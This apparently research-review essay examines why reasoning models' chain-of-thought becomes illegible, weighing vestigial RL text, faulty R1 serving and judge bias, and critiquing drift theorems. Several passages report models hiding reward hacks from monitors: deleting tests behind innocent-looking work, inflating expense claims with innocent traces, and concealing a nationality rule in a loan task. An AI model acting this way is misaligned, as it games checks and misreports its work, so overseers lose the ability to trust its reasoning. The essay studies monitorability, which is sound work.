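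Replacing words with dots is a better test than shuffling them, because shuffling leaves the words in the text. If a single word stands for a number, as "marble" stood for 11, the model may still find it after a shuffle, so accuracy might not drop even if the passage was encoded reasoning.

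## The case that it is left over from training

In his blog post *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Caleb Biddulph argues that illegible text might also do nothing for the trained model. He had expected reinforcement learning to make traces efficient, with every token being useful. He now thinks that traces often contain text that merely accompanied successful answers during training, much as evolution leaves behind organs that no longer have a function. He therefore suggests asking why strange passages went along with high reward, rather than how they help the model.

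Most of his examples are in plain English, but his argument also applies to gibberish. In a comment under *The unintelligibility is ours*, he attributes the odd wording of OpenAI's o3 to a slow drift that training did not discourage.

### How a right answer rewards an idle word

Biddulph's argument depends on how reinforcement learning assigns credit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the basic update for a language model, known as the policy gradient:

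∇J ≈ (R − b) · Σ_t ∇ log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the question, y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is everything the model wrote before it. R is the reward for the whole attempt, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward. Each term in the sum is the change to the model's weights that would make one token more likely. The factor (R − b) is outside the sum, so it multiplies every token's term equally.

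DeepSeek-AI's group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses each attempt's adjusted reward as this multiplier, called the advantage. If one attempt in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is about +2.65, and each wrong attempt's is about −0.38.

Suppose that at a certain point in its trace the model writes the word "lantern" one time in ten, and the word has no effect on the answer. If the word appears in the one correct attempt, the update pushes it up by 2.65. For each of the seven wrong attempts it appears in, the update pushes it down by 0.38. Since 7 × 0.38 is about 2.65, the pushes cancel on average.

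A correct answer reinforces every idle word in its trace, but this alone gives idle words no steady advantage. They can still spread by chance, because the upward and downward pushes on a word's probability rarely cancel exactly in any one batch, and over thousands of updates some words will become more likely. They can also spread as a side effect, because the same weights produce every token, so an update driven by one passage also changes the probability of others.

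A third possibility is that the word was once useful. Training consistently reinforces a word that improves the model's chances of success. If the model later learns to succeed without the word, training on average stops favoring it but doesn't start discouraging it, so the word can stay.

Biddulph suspects something like this happened when OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks that it could cheat on by deleting the tests. When a monitor penalized the model for mentioning the cheat, it wrote what looked like a long attempt to solve the real problem and then deleted the tests anyway. He guesses these attempts were useful early on, when the model was still trying to solve the problems, though he says this is speculation.

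*Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines what GRPO reinforces. In one example, Qwen3-4B-Base answered a geometry problem correctly, but wrote broken formulas, some Korean and the stray word "Daisy" before the valid solution. All of this text received an advantage of 2.6458. The researchers also had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in a smaller model's successful attempts during its first 50 training updates. Claude marked between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens at each checkpoint they analysed, so the errors persisted. The counts include ordinary mistakes as well as gibberish, and they don't show that training created the errors.

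Lou and colleagues then reduced the credit for tokens that were much less likely than the model's own predictions suggested they should be. The smaller model's average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 28.6% to 31.8%, when it should have fallen if those tokens had been valuable. Removing the credit entirely worked less well than reducing it, which suggests that a few of the rare tokens were worth learning.

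Gibberish has reportedly spread in a larger model as well. One commenter quotes *CWM* (2025), Meta's paper on a 32-billion-parameter coding model, which describes gibberish becoming rarer early in reinforcement learning because it usually lowers the reward. It can increase later, when some attempts that contain gibberish succeed and training reinforces them.

### The loan case

Biddulph's main test used a model from *Do models say what they learn?*, a study by Andy Arditi and colleagues. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO to assess invented loan applications. The model wrote an analysis and then recommended approval or rejection. The reward depended mostly on whether the recommendation followed a hidden rule to approve every Canadian and reject every American. The model learned the rule within about 150 updates and followed it on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. In its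 analyses, it discussed income, employment and age but never gave nationality as a reason.

A rule this simple doesn't need a written analysis, so Biddulph predicted that the trained model could do without one. Arditi tested this for him by starting the model's reply at the recommendation, leaving no room for a trace. Accuracy fell to 73.6% with the original prompt, which still asked for an analysis, and to 81.3% with a prompt that asked only for the recommendation. Biddulph concluded that the reasoning was vestigial and that the remaining drop came from the model's confusion in an unfamiliar situation.

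The difference between the two prompts gives him some support. The trace was missing both times, so the extra 8 points came from the wording of the prompt. But about half the applicants were Canadian, so guessing would score about 50%, and at 81.3% the model had still lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing. Retraining it to answer without a trace would have shown how much of that loss was confusion, but nobody did this.

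Another experiment by Arditi and colleagues is harder to reconcile with Biddulph's conclusion. They took 1,200 cases in which the trace didn't mention nationality, changed the applicant's nationality in the prompt, and kept the original trace. If the recommendations had not depended on the trace, they should have changed with the nationality, but about 85% stayed the same.

The traces evidently contained the decision in a disguised form. When a Canadian's expenses exceeded his income by $1,090, the model called the deficit a minor concern. For an American with identical finances, it called the deficit a sign of financial strain. The final recommendation then mostly followed the tone of the analysis. Biddulph allows for this in a footnote about a model that writes some indicator of nationality and reads it back later, which he regards as internal reasoning "with extra steps".

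The two experiments are compatible because a model can rely on a note it could have managed without. A person who can work out 17 × 24 mentally may still write down 408 and copy it from the page. If someone changes the note to 418, the person's answer will be wrong. In the same way, the loan traces were partly redundant but still affected the model's answers.

A commenter on Biddulph's post describes a clearer example of reasoning text that a model doesn't use. The commenter rewarded a model for claiming more money in expenses and penalized it for openly planning to lie. The model learned to inflate the figures while writing innocent traces, and it kept inflating them when the commenter scrambled or deleted the traces. The comment gives few details, but the result is what we would expect if the reasoning were vestigial.

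Both tasks are simple enough for a model to do in a single forward pass. Another commenter asked what would happen with a 20-line proof, which is too complex for one pass. Biddulph replied that a model might learn to do five steps in each pass and still write out all 20. Much of the text would then be redundant, but some of it would have to carry results forward.

### Why Biddulph rejects "vestigially useful"

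Biddulph thought Jose's phrase contradicted itself, because "vestigial" implies "useless". But in his comment on *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, he conceded that vestigial text can be useful in a loose sense. A model that has always seen certain meaningless tokens may get confused without them, as he thought the loan model did. He distinguished this from Jose's idea that the tokens trigger useful computation. A trigger would give the model information that it uses to continue. In Biddulph's account, the tokens provide no information, but when they are missing, the model abandons what it would normally do.

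He accepted that Jose's truncation result rules out the strongest version of his view, in which removing the text has no effect. The result is still consistent with a weaker version, in which removing the text only confuses the model. The retraining he proposed could test that version.

Vestigial text should also disappear if it lowers the model's reward. One commenter doubted that it would survive training that rewarded only correct answers and penalized long traces. Biddulph agreed that a length penalty would probably remove it. He advised against using a length penalty anyway, because it would also reward a model for packing more reasoning into fewer tokens, possibly in a form that people can't read.

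### Jose's high-entropy tokens

Biddulph's account explains why useless text might persist, but not why it would become illegible. Jose suggested that training concentrates on a few tokens where the model is uncertain and neglects the words around them. The research he describes matches *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025).

They measured uncertainty by entropy. If p_j is the probability of the j-th token in the vocabulary, the entropy at that point in the text is

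H = −Σ_j p_j log p_j

The entropy of a next-token prediction is 0 when the next token is certain and about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. In over a million tokens from Qwen3-8B, about half had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672. The most uncertain tokens were words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", and the most predictable were word endings and pieces of code or formulas.

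Wang and colleagues then trained models using updates from only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 70.7% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 66.6% with updates from all tokens. For an 8-billion-parameter model the scores were almost the same, at 54.2% and 53.7%. Lou and colleagues also found almost no difference when they tried the method on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Training on only the other 80% of tokens worked much worse.

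So Jose reads the paper correctly, but it gives little support to his explanation of illegibility. The important tokens it identifies are ordinary English connectives. Ordinary training also updates on the predictable tokens, which is why Wang and colleagues had to block those updates deliberately. When they followed a 14-billion-parameter model through normal training, the entropy of the predictable tokens barely changed. After 1,360 steps, the positions with the highest entropy still overlapped by about 87% with those in the untrained model. If training leaves the predictable tokens this stable, they should stay readable.

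Another of their experiments points to a simpler source of nonsense. They raised the sampling temperature separately for uncertain and predictable tokens. A higher temperature did far less harm at uncertain tokens than at predictable ones, where it could make the model write nonsense. That makes sense, because "however" and "but" may both be reasonable ways to continue, while a partly written word usually has only one correct ending.

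### Training small models to write gibberish

In a January 2026 study, *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, researchers in SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research, deliberately tried to produce useful illegible reasoning. They used GRPO to further train two small models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, that DeepSeek-AI had trained to imitate R1. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and Big-Math, a larger collection that includes some olympiad problems.

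**High temperature.** In the first set of experiments, the researchers sampled the model's training attempts at a temperature of 1.5 and added a small reward for entropy. In several runs on GSM8K, accuracy held steady or rose while the traces filled up with nonsense. One problem asked how many weeks Carrie must babysit at $80 a week to buy an $800 phone if she gets $240 for her old one. The model wrote fragments of code and text in half a dozen writing systems between its sentences, but it also wrote that $800 − $240 = $560 and that $560 / $80 = 7 weeks. Some of the same odd tokens, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in runs with different random seeds.

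The entropy bonus rewarded the model for being unpredictable, so this gibberish isn't quite a leftover. On GSM8K, the nonsense mostly or entirely disappeared when the researchers removed the bonus or lowered the temperature to 1.3. A run on about 64,000 Big-Math problems is closer to Biddulph's idea. It used a temperature of 1.5 but no bonus, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model eventually wrote some nonsense even when the researchers sampled from it at the normal temperature of 1. By then the model had learned to produce the odd tokens, so they weren't just sampling noise. On a problem about walnut trees, it wrote "FFFFFF need to find the total number", with "FFFFFF" in place of "I", and still got the right answer.

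The researchers also reversed the usual penalty for diverging from a reference copy of the model, so the model got a higher reward for writing differently from the copy. It often solved the problem in clear English and then added junk, in one case a pair of punctuation marks repeated for hundreds of tokens. Junk added after the problem was solved can't have helped solve it. Adding it was simply the easiest way to get the extra reward. At a temperature of 0.3, some models stayed fully legible despite the same incentive.

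The researchers also rewarded the 7-billion-parameter model for keeping its answers close to a set length, hoping it would compress its reasoning into something unreadable but useful. When some problems had a 10-token budget and others a 500-token budget, the model used about 270 tokens on the 10-token problems and got 86.5% of them right, compared with 88.8% of the others. When every problem had a 50-token budget, it eventually wrote answers of exactly that length, with almost no working. When the researchers lowered the budget gradually, answers shrank to about 180 tokens and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, but the text remained mostly legible.

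A commenter reported that pushing a model toward longer traces produced gibberish. While training a 4-billion-parameter model to forecast events, the commenter penalized traces that strayed from a target length. The traces were normal with a target of around 600 tokens, strange at 1,000, and complete nonsense at 1,600. The commenter thought the model had run out of useful reasoning and padded its traces with harmless filler. The logs no longer exist, so this is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a length target can encourage useless text as well as remove it.

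The SPAR researchers concluded, mainly from reading the traces, that their models had learned to ignore the gibberish. This evidence is more convincing here than it would be for a hard chemistry question, because when every step of a short sum is written in plain English, the gibberish can't be supplying a missing step. It could still give the model extra room to compute, although grade-school problems hardly need it.

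The researchers say a more rigorous test would be to delete the gibberish, retrain on the cleaned traces, and compare the result with a model trained on the originals. They credit the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger with suggesting this test, but they didn't run it. Their models were also far smaller than R1 or QwQ, and may have been too small to invent a useful code. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* reports that a separate attempt to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason usefully in illegible text failed after about 4,000 steps.

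Longer training might change the result. According to one reply to the SPAR study, a model will eventually learn to make some use of its gibberish, because the gibberish is already there and using it occasionally yields more reward than never using it. The policy gradient makes this plausible, because once a later step depends even slightly on an odd token, that token affects the chance of success, and training can begin to favour it steadily. The Big-Math run lasted only about 500 updates at the study's usual batch size, which may have been too short for this to happen.

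If the reply is right, experiments on different models will seem to contradict each other. In some models, the gibberish will have no effect on the answer. In others it will help, but plain words would work as well, and in others accuracy will drop without it. These could all be stages of one process, in which text left over from training gradually takes on a function.

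## The case that it came from faulty serving and grading

A faulty server can fill a trace with gibberish that the same model wouldn't write elsewhere, and a judge model can give bad grades to text that makes sense. The explanations so far all assume instead that the model learned to write its illegible text. Bad serving undermined Jose's figures for R1, and questionable grading makes his figures for QwQ harder to interpret.

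### A disagreement about which server was broken

R1 is an open model, so any company can download it and sell access to it. Jose used R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes each request to one of several such companies, called providers. Nostalgebraist had also used R1 this way and found its traces fluent throughout, even on hard GPQA questions, except with badly configured providers. With those, R1 sometimes produced incoherent strings of tokens in both its traces and its answers. According to *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, Jose's samples resembled this incoherent text and not the odd wording of OpenAI's o3.

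Jose replied that some providers had returned legible traces but that, as he remembered, these were the ones marked as serving a quantized copy of R1. Quantization stores each of a model's weights in fewer bits, which saves memory but can make the model slightly worse. When he kept only the providers without that mark, he found illegible traces fairly consistently. If he was right, illegible traces were normal for R1, and the legible ones came from degraded copies.

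Both of them therefore thought the provider made a difference. They disagreed about which providers were running R1 properly.

### How a server produces token soup

The software that draws each token runs on the server, so a mistake in it changes the text even when the model's weights are intact. For example, the temperature may be set too high, or the cutoff for improbable tokens may be missing. One such cutoff, top-p sampling, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold and discards the rest. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives 0.99 and 0.999 as typical thresholds.

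Suppose that at each point sensible tokens share 99.5% of the probability, and thousands of senseless ones share the other 0.5%. With a threshold of 0.99, the server never draws a senseless token. If it ignores the threshold, about one token in 200 is senseless, or about 50 in a trace of 10,000 tokens. A final answer of 100 tokens would still have about a 61% chance (0.995 to the power 100) of containing no senseless tokens.

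A fault that affects every token equally can therefore leave a garbled trace and a clean answer. This weakens one of Jose's arguments, since he took the return to clear language in the answer as a sign that the models weren't simply losing coherence. Such a fault could also explain why traces got worse towards the end, because each stray token may make the next ones stranger.

Faults like this do happen. In August 2025, a misconfiguration on Anthropic's servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A reply to a question in English could have a Thai greeting in the middle, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The same models on other companies' platforms were unaffected.

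A second bug involved the precision of the arithmetic. Some operations ran in 16 bits and others in 32, so they could give different results for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped from consideration. An attempted fix exposed a deeper fault, which appeared or disappeared depending on factors such as which operations ran before or after it. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, so the fact that about half of Jose's R1 traces were fairly legible isn't evidence against a server fault.

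Nobody has identified what was wrong at Targon, the provider behind Jose's R1 data, and Targon no longer offers R1 through OpenRouter. The look of the gibberish doesn't show whether faulty serving caused it, because training can also produce something close to token soup. The small models in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* wrote it in their final answers as well as their traces. Finding out whether serving or training produced a particular sample requires running the same model on another server.

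### The rerun on Novita

Nostalgebraist reran Jose's code, changing only the provider. The test used the first 100 questions of GPQA-Diamond, with three attempts at each and GPT-4o as the judge. Jose's settings had named two providers, but every request in his logs went to Targon. By the time of the rerun, only Novita and Microsoft's Azure still offered R1 through OpenRouter. Azure's responses often had no final answer, apparently because the model reached its length limit while still reasoning, so nostalgebraist used only Novita.

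| | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Standard deviation | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Traces scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from Novita scored above 5, and only three scored 5. The judge faulted those three for chemical notation, repetition and unclear phrasing. Another run on all of GPQA-Diamond, with one attempt per question, gave broadly similar results. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* also notes that none of the runs in Jose's public repository matched his paper's figure of 29.4% of R1's traces scoring 7 or more, though the average and standard deviation did match.

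L. Bernick ran into the same difficulty in April 2026. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes how Bernick ran Jose's code on R1 and found nothing like the original gibberish. The worst trace, graded 5, was a long attempt at an organic chemistry problem, written in ordinary English that was tedious but that a chemist could follow. R1 worked out which groups were attached to which carbon atoms, went back and forth over their arrangement in space, and eventually gave up on part of it.

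Bernick also had GPT-4o regrade all of the original R1 traces, and the new scores largely matched the old ones. This rules out that an OpenAI update had made the judge more lenient, so the difference came from the text being graded.

### Why accuracy counts for more than the labels

The legibility scores alone can't show which server was faulty. Jose suspected that the legible copies were the degraded ones because of the providers' quantization labels, but the settings file in his repository specified Targon's 8-bit version of R1, and Novita also served R1 in 8 bits. Even accurate labels would have given only the number of bits used to store each weight, which wouldn't have revealed a wrong temperature, a missing cutoff or a software bug.

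Accuracy is better evidence because a fault that corrupts a model's tokens should make its answers worse, and it is hard to see how it could improve them. R1 answered more accurately on Novita, so nostalgebraist argued that Novita's copy must have been closer to the original, unless Novita was secretly running a better model. A comparison with DeepSeek-AI's own servers would have been stronger evidence, but the company had stopped offering R1 there.

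The clearest improvement on Novita was that R1 gave fewer wholly wrong answers. The share of incorrect answers differed by 11.5 percentage points between the servers, or about three standard errors with roughly 300 attempts on each. The share of fully correct answers differed by 3.9 points, or about one standard error, which could easily be chance. Both estimates treat the attempts as independent, which is only roughly true because there were three per question.

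The errors on Targon were concentrated in the illegible traces. Of the 60 traces that scored 7 or more for illegibility, 42 (70%) led to wrong answers. Those 60 made up 20.3% of the total, which implies about 295 traces, of which about 119 led to wrong answers. Of the other 235, about 77 (33%) led to wrong answers. That is not far above Novita's error rate of 28.8%, so the illegible traces account for most of the gap between Targon and Novita.

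nostalgebraist compared the two servers on the same questions, because R1's illegible traces might have come from harder questions that it would have got wrong anyway. On questions where the three Targon traces had an average score of 7 or more, 78% of the Targon answers were wrong, against 48% of the Novita answers. The questions were hard even on Novita, but difficulty doesn't explain the 30-point gap between the servers.

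Luck might explain some of them. If R1 sometimes goes wrong on a problem by chance and writes nonsense as a result, then choosing questions because one set of attempts contained nonsense also selects unlucky attempts. A new set of attempts at those questions would look better on any server, including Targon. Jose's repository contains a second, similar run of R1, which might show how large this effect is. The overall gap of 11.5 points isn't affected by this selection, because it includes every question.

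Another weakness is that both reruns relied on Novita. Jose said that a low temperature reduces illegibility, so if Novita had ignored the requested temperature and used a lower one, R1's traces would probably have been cleaner, and its answers might have improved too. Targon would then have run R1 as requested, and Jose's settings would have caused the gibberish. Whether the fault lay with Targon or with those settings, the gibberish would come from how the model was run, and R1 could do at least as well without it.

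### Jose's concession

Jose called the rerun "pretty convincing". He accepted that bad server setups had contaminated his results and that the paper "doesn't substantiate some of its claims and conclusions with good evidence". He had relied on OpenRouter's labels when he should have tested how capable R1 was on each provider. This was his first time writing up results as a paper instead of a blog post, and he had felt that all the claims ought to look substantial and clean. The uncertainty about the providers had let him make claims he could defend to reviewers, but he now thought he should have held himself to a higher standard. In hindsight, he wrote, the work should have been "a mildly interesting blogpost about a subset of the results". He apologized for not doing that and wasn't sure what to do with the paper.

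He still thought the QwQ results were worth attention, and he pointed out that the gibberish R1 produced on Targon might have helped it, even if readable text would have helped more. Nostalgebraist agreed, but had a hunch, which nobody has tested, that R1 would have done about as well if it had stopped reasoning when the gibberish began.

Nostalgebraist's results refute Jose's claim about how often R1 writes illegible text. None of roughly 300 traces scored 7 or more for illegibility, which would be unlikely if the true rate on these questions were much above 1%. The well-known samples of R1's gibberish no longer illustrate what reinforcement learning does to a model, and they are also poor evidence of encoded reasoning. To the extent that a faulty server drew those tokens at random, their wording can't have carried intermediate results.

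Clean traces from R1 don't show that reinforcement learning leaves reasoning readable, either, because, as Bernick points out, DeepSeek-AI trained for readability when it developed R1 from R1-Zero. R1-Zero, which scored worst in Jose's study, would be the better test, but providers no longer offer it, so checking its score would be harder and more expensive. Until someone checks it, the score is doubtful, although DeepSeek-AI also reported that R1-Zero's readability was poor, which suggests that some of the illegibility was real.

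### What the judge penalized

Jose had also heard that his judge gave inflated scores to legible but hard-to-follow reasoning. He thought this was a smaller problem than the servers, and for R1 he was right. GPT-4o graded the traces from both servers with the same prompt, so its biases can't account for the drop from 4.3 to 2.3.

The choice of judge matters more for QwQ, whose traces got similar or higher scores when Bernick generated new ones. Bernick had several other models grade those traces with Jose's original prompt, and they disagreed significantly with one another. So although GPT-4o's scores are repeatable, another judge could have put the same trace on the other side of a cutoff such as 6.

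Bernick then looked for what was raising GPT-4o's illegibility scores. QwQ often switches into Chinese. Bernick took a random sample of traces that contained non-Latin characters and had a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, translate the foreign passages and assess whether they made sense in context. It judged that almost all of them did. Yet traces with at least 100 Chinese characters were much more likely to get a high illegibility score from GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mentioned language switching more often when it gave a high score.

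Bernick also found that traces with many expressions of self-doubt, such as "wait", "hmm", "hold on" and "I'm not sure", were more likely to score badly. GPT-4o's explanations for bad scores mentioned confusion or backtracking more often. Repetition made no apparent difference, and too few traces had strange punctuation to tell whether it mattered.

These are correlations, and trace length may explain some of them. Longer traces have more room for Chinese characters and second thoughts, and they also tended to be less legible in Jose's data. GPT-4o-mini may also have turned some garbled Chinese into sensible English when translating. Still, the findings give good reason to think that QwQ traces with a score of 6 or 7 are often more legible than gibberish. Very high scores were rare. Bernick left scores of 8 and 9 out of one part of the analysis because only eight traces scored 8 and only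 one scored 9.

Using several judges only partly solves the problem. *CLORE* averages three judges, which reduces the effect of any one judge's bias, but if all three penalize a change of language, the average score will include that penalty. The prompt can introduce the same bias. The judge in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* was told to consider non-English text when rating legibility, which suits a model that should be writing in English but would penalize a bilingual one.

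This affects how to read the truncation experiment, because the judge's scores determined where Jose cut QwQ's traces. If the judge scored self-doubt as illegible, some cuts fell where QwQ had begun to recheck its work, and it had to answer before it could correct itself. That would lower its accuracy even if the trace contained no illegible text.

### Whether QwQ's server was sound

QwQ can also suffer from bad serving, though Jose's tentative view that the Qwen results depend less on the provider is plausible. In *【乱码问题】输入约1w长度,输出超过1000长度,结尾部分会乱码。稳定复现!*, a thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, chizhu reported that QwQ reliably produced garbled text at the end of its output when the input was about 10,000 long and the output more than 1,000. Another user replied that updating vLLM, a program for running language models, and changing two of its settings would fix the problem. This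 is a single report, and the thread doesn't confirm that the fix worked, but Jose found the same pattern of garbling towards the end of long outputs in QwQ's traces.

Bernick's rerun of QwQ doesn't settle whether the original server was working properly. High scores in a second set of traces could mean that QwQ really writes illegible text, that the judge was again penalizing Chinese and hesitation, or that the second server was also faulty. As of October 2026, no later study appears to have repeated the truncation on QwQ. Nobody has refuted the 36% increase in wrong answers that Jose reported, or reproduced it on a server they had checked first.

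Such a check could follow Jose's own advice by running QwQ on several providers and comparing its accuracy on each with Alibaba's published scores. Lower accuracy would reveal a faulty server, but matching scores wouldn't fully rule one out. Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults on its servers partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and QwQ may too. Anthropic has since added tests that look for unexpected characters in the output. For QwQ, those tests would need to distinguish characters caused by a server fault from the Chinese that the model produces when served correctly.

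## The case that illegibility comes with higher performance

Sullivan and Koller (October 2026) argue that models can't reason as well in plain language, so developers can't insist on readable traces without lowering performance. They prove that limiting how far a model drifts from human language also limits the reward it can earn. They conclude that developers will have to accept more drift to keep improving their best models with RLVR. The proof works, but its definition of "drift" includes much more than illegible text.

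### How the theorems define drift

Sullivan and Koller treat a model π as a table of probabilities for every possible pair of a trace z and an answer y, given a question x. They compare it with P, the probabilities that human language would give to the same pairs. Written out in full, their drift measure is the expected KL divergence from P to π:

LD(π) = E_x [ Σ_{z,y} P(z, y | x) · ln( P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x) ) ]

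For each pair, the formula takes the logarithm of how many times more likely the pair is in human language than in the model's output. It then averages over what people would write and over the questions. The result is 0 if the model writes exactly as people do, and infinite if it never writes something that people sometimes write. Nobody can compute P, so the formula is useful only in proofs.

The theorems measure success by the expected reward R(π), which is the average probability that the model gives to the correct answer.

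**RLVR permits unlimited drift.** If π_n is the model at the end of a training run in which the expected reward never falls, then

sup LD(π_n) = ∞

where sup is the smallest limit on drift that holds for all such runs. To prove this, Sullivan and Koller imagine a model that always gives the right answer, but only after the trace that people are least likely to write. They blend the starting model with more and more of the imaginary one. The reward never falls, and the drift grows without limit.

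**Supervised fine-tuning bounds drift.** Here they consider runs in which the model's fit to the example texts never gets worse. For these runs there is a finite number γ such that

LD(π_n) ≤ γ

The example texts are a fixed distance from human language, and a model that keeps fitting them at least as well as it did at the start can't move arbitrarily far from them.

**Capping drift caps reward.** For every cap ε on drift, there is a looser cap δ that allows a higher reward:

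max_{LD(π) ≤ δ} R(π) > max_{LD(π) ≤ ε} R(π)

A perfect model never gives a wrong answer. People sometimes do, so the perfect model has infinite drift and exceeds any finite cap. The best model under a given cap is therefore imperfect, and blending in a little of the perfect model would raise its reward. No model under the cap has a higher reward than the best one, so the blend must exceed the cap.

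### Tests on small models

Sullivan and Koller suggest that drift is a side effect of learning tasks that are new to the model, because these require it to discover new behaviour. If the model can already do the task in some form before RLVR, training should mainly make that behaviour more frequent without changing the language.

They tested this on GSM8K's grade-school math problems with small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models that had been trained only to predict text. They trained each model with RLVR in five runs and with supervised fine-tuning on written solutions in five others. The task was largely new to Llama and Gemma. Before this training, Qwen could often solve a problem, but it then kept writing new questions and answers, and the scoring program counted only the last answer. About two-thirds of Qwen's improvement under RLVR came from learning to stop after answering the original problem.

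To measure trace legibility, they cut each trace at ten points and had three small chat models guess the answer it was leading to. The chat models didn't see the question, and a guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. To measure self-legibility, they replaced the chat models with the other four runs of the same model under the same training. The last two columns of the table give the area between the RLVR and fine-tuning curves. A negative number means the RLVR traces were harder to follow than the fine-tuning traces.

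| Model | Untrained: first answer right | Untrained: last answer right | After RLVR | After fine-tuning | Trace legibility | Self-legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 6% | 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 1B | 2% | 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 41% | 20% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

As predicted, RLVR made the traces of the two models new to the task harder to follow, and made almost no difference to Qwen's. The effects kept the same direction when Sullivan and Koller compared versions of each model with similar accuracy. But Qwen was the only model already familiar with the task, so some other difference between it and the rest could explain the result.

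The experiment doesn't support the idea that drift improves performance. Llama and Gemma drifted more and solved fewer problems under RLVR than under fine-tuning. Qwen did better under RLVR, but its traces stayed legible. Sullivan and Koller say they have not yet tested their third theorem experimentally.

The "drifted" traces were also mostly readable. One Llama model wrote that Siobhan has 2 fewer jewels than Aaron, "which is 2 - 25 = 23". Another described the $100 price of grooming a dog as the cost of the dog. This is clumsy or confused English, but Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that it is much more readable than the gibberish some larger models produce. The legibility scores may also partly reflect familiarity, because the fine-tuned models imitated GSM8K's written solutions and the chat models that read the traces may have seen similar text in training.

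The models used the content of their traces. When Sullivan and Koller replaced a model's trace with one of similar length from another question, the probability of the original answer dropped. In the first RLVR run of each model, the average drop was 0.69 for Llama, 0.34 for Gemma and 0.90 for Qwen. This is good evidence, but only about whole traces, which were full of readable arithmetic.

The self-legibility scores suggest that separate runs of Llama and Gemma drifted in different directions. If one unusual way of writing were much better for solving these problems, separate runs would tend to converge on it. This looks more like random drift among wordings that work about equally well.

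### Confidence also counts as drift

The drift measure in the third theorem includes both drift in the trace and drift in the answer once the trace is fixed. The theorem would matter a great deal for illegible reasoning if drift could come only from the trace, but it can also come from the answer.

Suppose that people who write out their working on some question then give the correct answer with probability 0.6 and a wrong one with probability 0.4. A model writes exactly the same traces as they do, equally often, but gives the correct answer 99% of the time. The drift in its traces is zero. Its total drift is

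0.6 · ln(0.6 / 0.99) + 0.4 · ln(0.4 / 0.01) ≈ 1.2

If training raises its accuracy to 99.99%, with the traces still unchanged, the total becomes

0.6 · ln(0.6 / 0.9999) + 0.4 · ln(0.4 / 0.0001) ≈ 3.0

The model's drift has more than doubled, although every trace is as readable as before. A cap of 2 would limit its accuracy to about 99.87%, so the theorem is correct that the cap reduces reward. The loss here is about a tenth of a percentage point and is unrelated to legibility.

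The measure can also miss gibberish. A model could write nonsense in half its responses and write exactly as people do in the other half. It would still give every human response at least half the probability that response has in human writing, so its drift would be at most ln 2, or about 0.69. By this measure, it would be closer to human language than the model that writes human traces and answers correctly 99% of the time.

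Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their third theorem can come entirely from the answers, but maintain that this is still language drift. Their example is a problem so hard that people nearly always get it wrong. If a model kept writing the same mistaken traces as people and then gave the right answer, the traces would no longer mean what they appear to mean.

That would make the traces misleading, but the model could instead write a correct solution in clear English that few people would have found. The solution has a low probability in human language, so a model that usually wrote it would count as having drifted, even though a reader could follow every step.

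The theorem doesn't show that hard problems require strange language, either. It treats a model as any table of probabilities, with no limit on computation. In that setting, a model can keep human traces and still get arbitrarily close to a perfect score. A real model may need its trace to work out the answer, and experiments would have to show whether plain language is good enough for that. Sullivan and Koller say they don't know how quickly the attainable reward rises as the cap loosens, and that some tasks may need very little drift.

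### What DeepSeek's language reward cost

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1's performance fell slightly when DeepSeek-AI added a reward to make its traces more readable. The reward was equal to the share of words in the trace that belonged to the target language. Sullivan and Koller suggest that their theorem may explain the drop.

DeepSeek-AI measured how the language reward affected performance in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that it had trained to imitate R1. Without the reward, the model's traces mixed languages more and more as training continued, while with it they stayed consistent. The model's mathematics score was comparable either way, but its coding score was slightly lower with the reward.

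This reward depends on which language the words come from, regardless of whether they make sense. A sensible 200-word trace with 20 Chinese words and the rest in English would earn 0.9, while gibberish made entirely of English words would earn the full 1. The experiment therefore shows that avoiding mixed languages reduces performance slightly, but it provides little evidence about how avoiding gibberish would affect performance.

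DeepSeek-AI's results for the full-sized models are mixed. R1 beat the less readable R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME (79.8% to 77.9%) and on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench (65.9% to 50.0%). It scored lower on GPQA-Diamond (71.5% to 75.8%) and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% to 88.1%). R1 went through several extra stages of training, so these differences don't isolate the effect of readability, but they make it unlikely that readability greatly reduces performance across all tasks.

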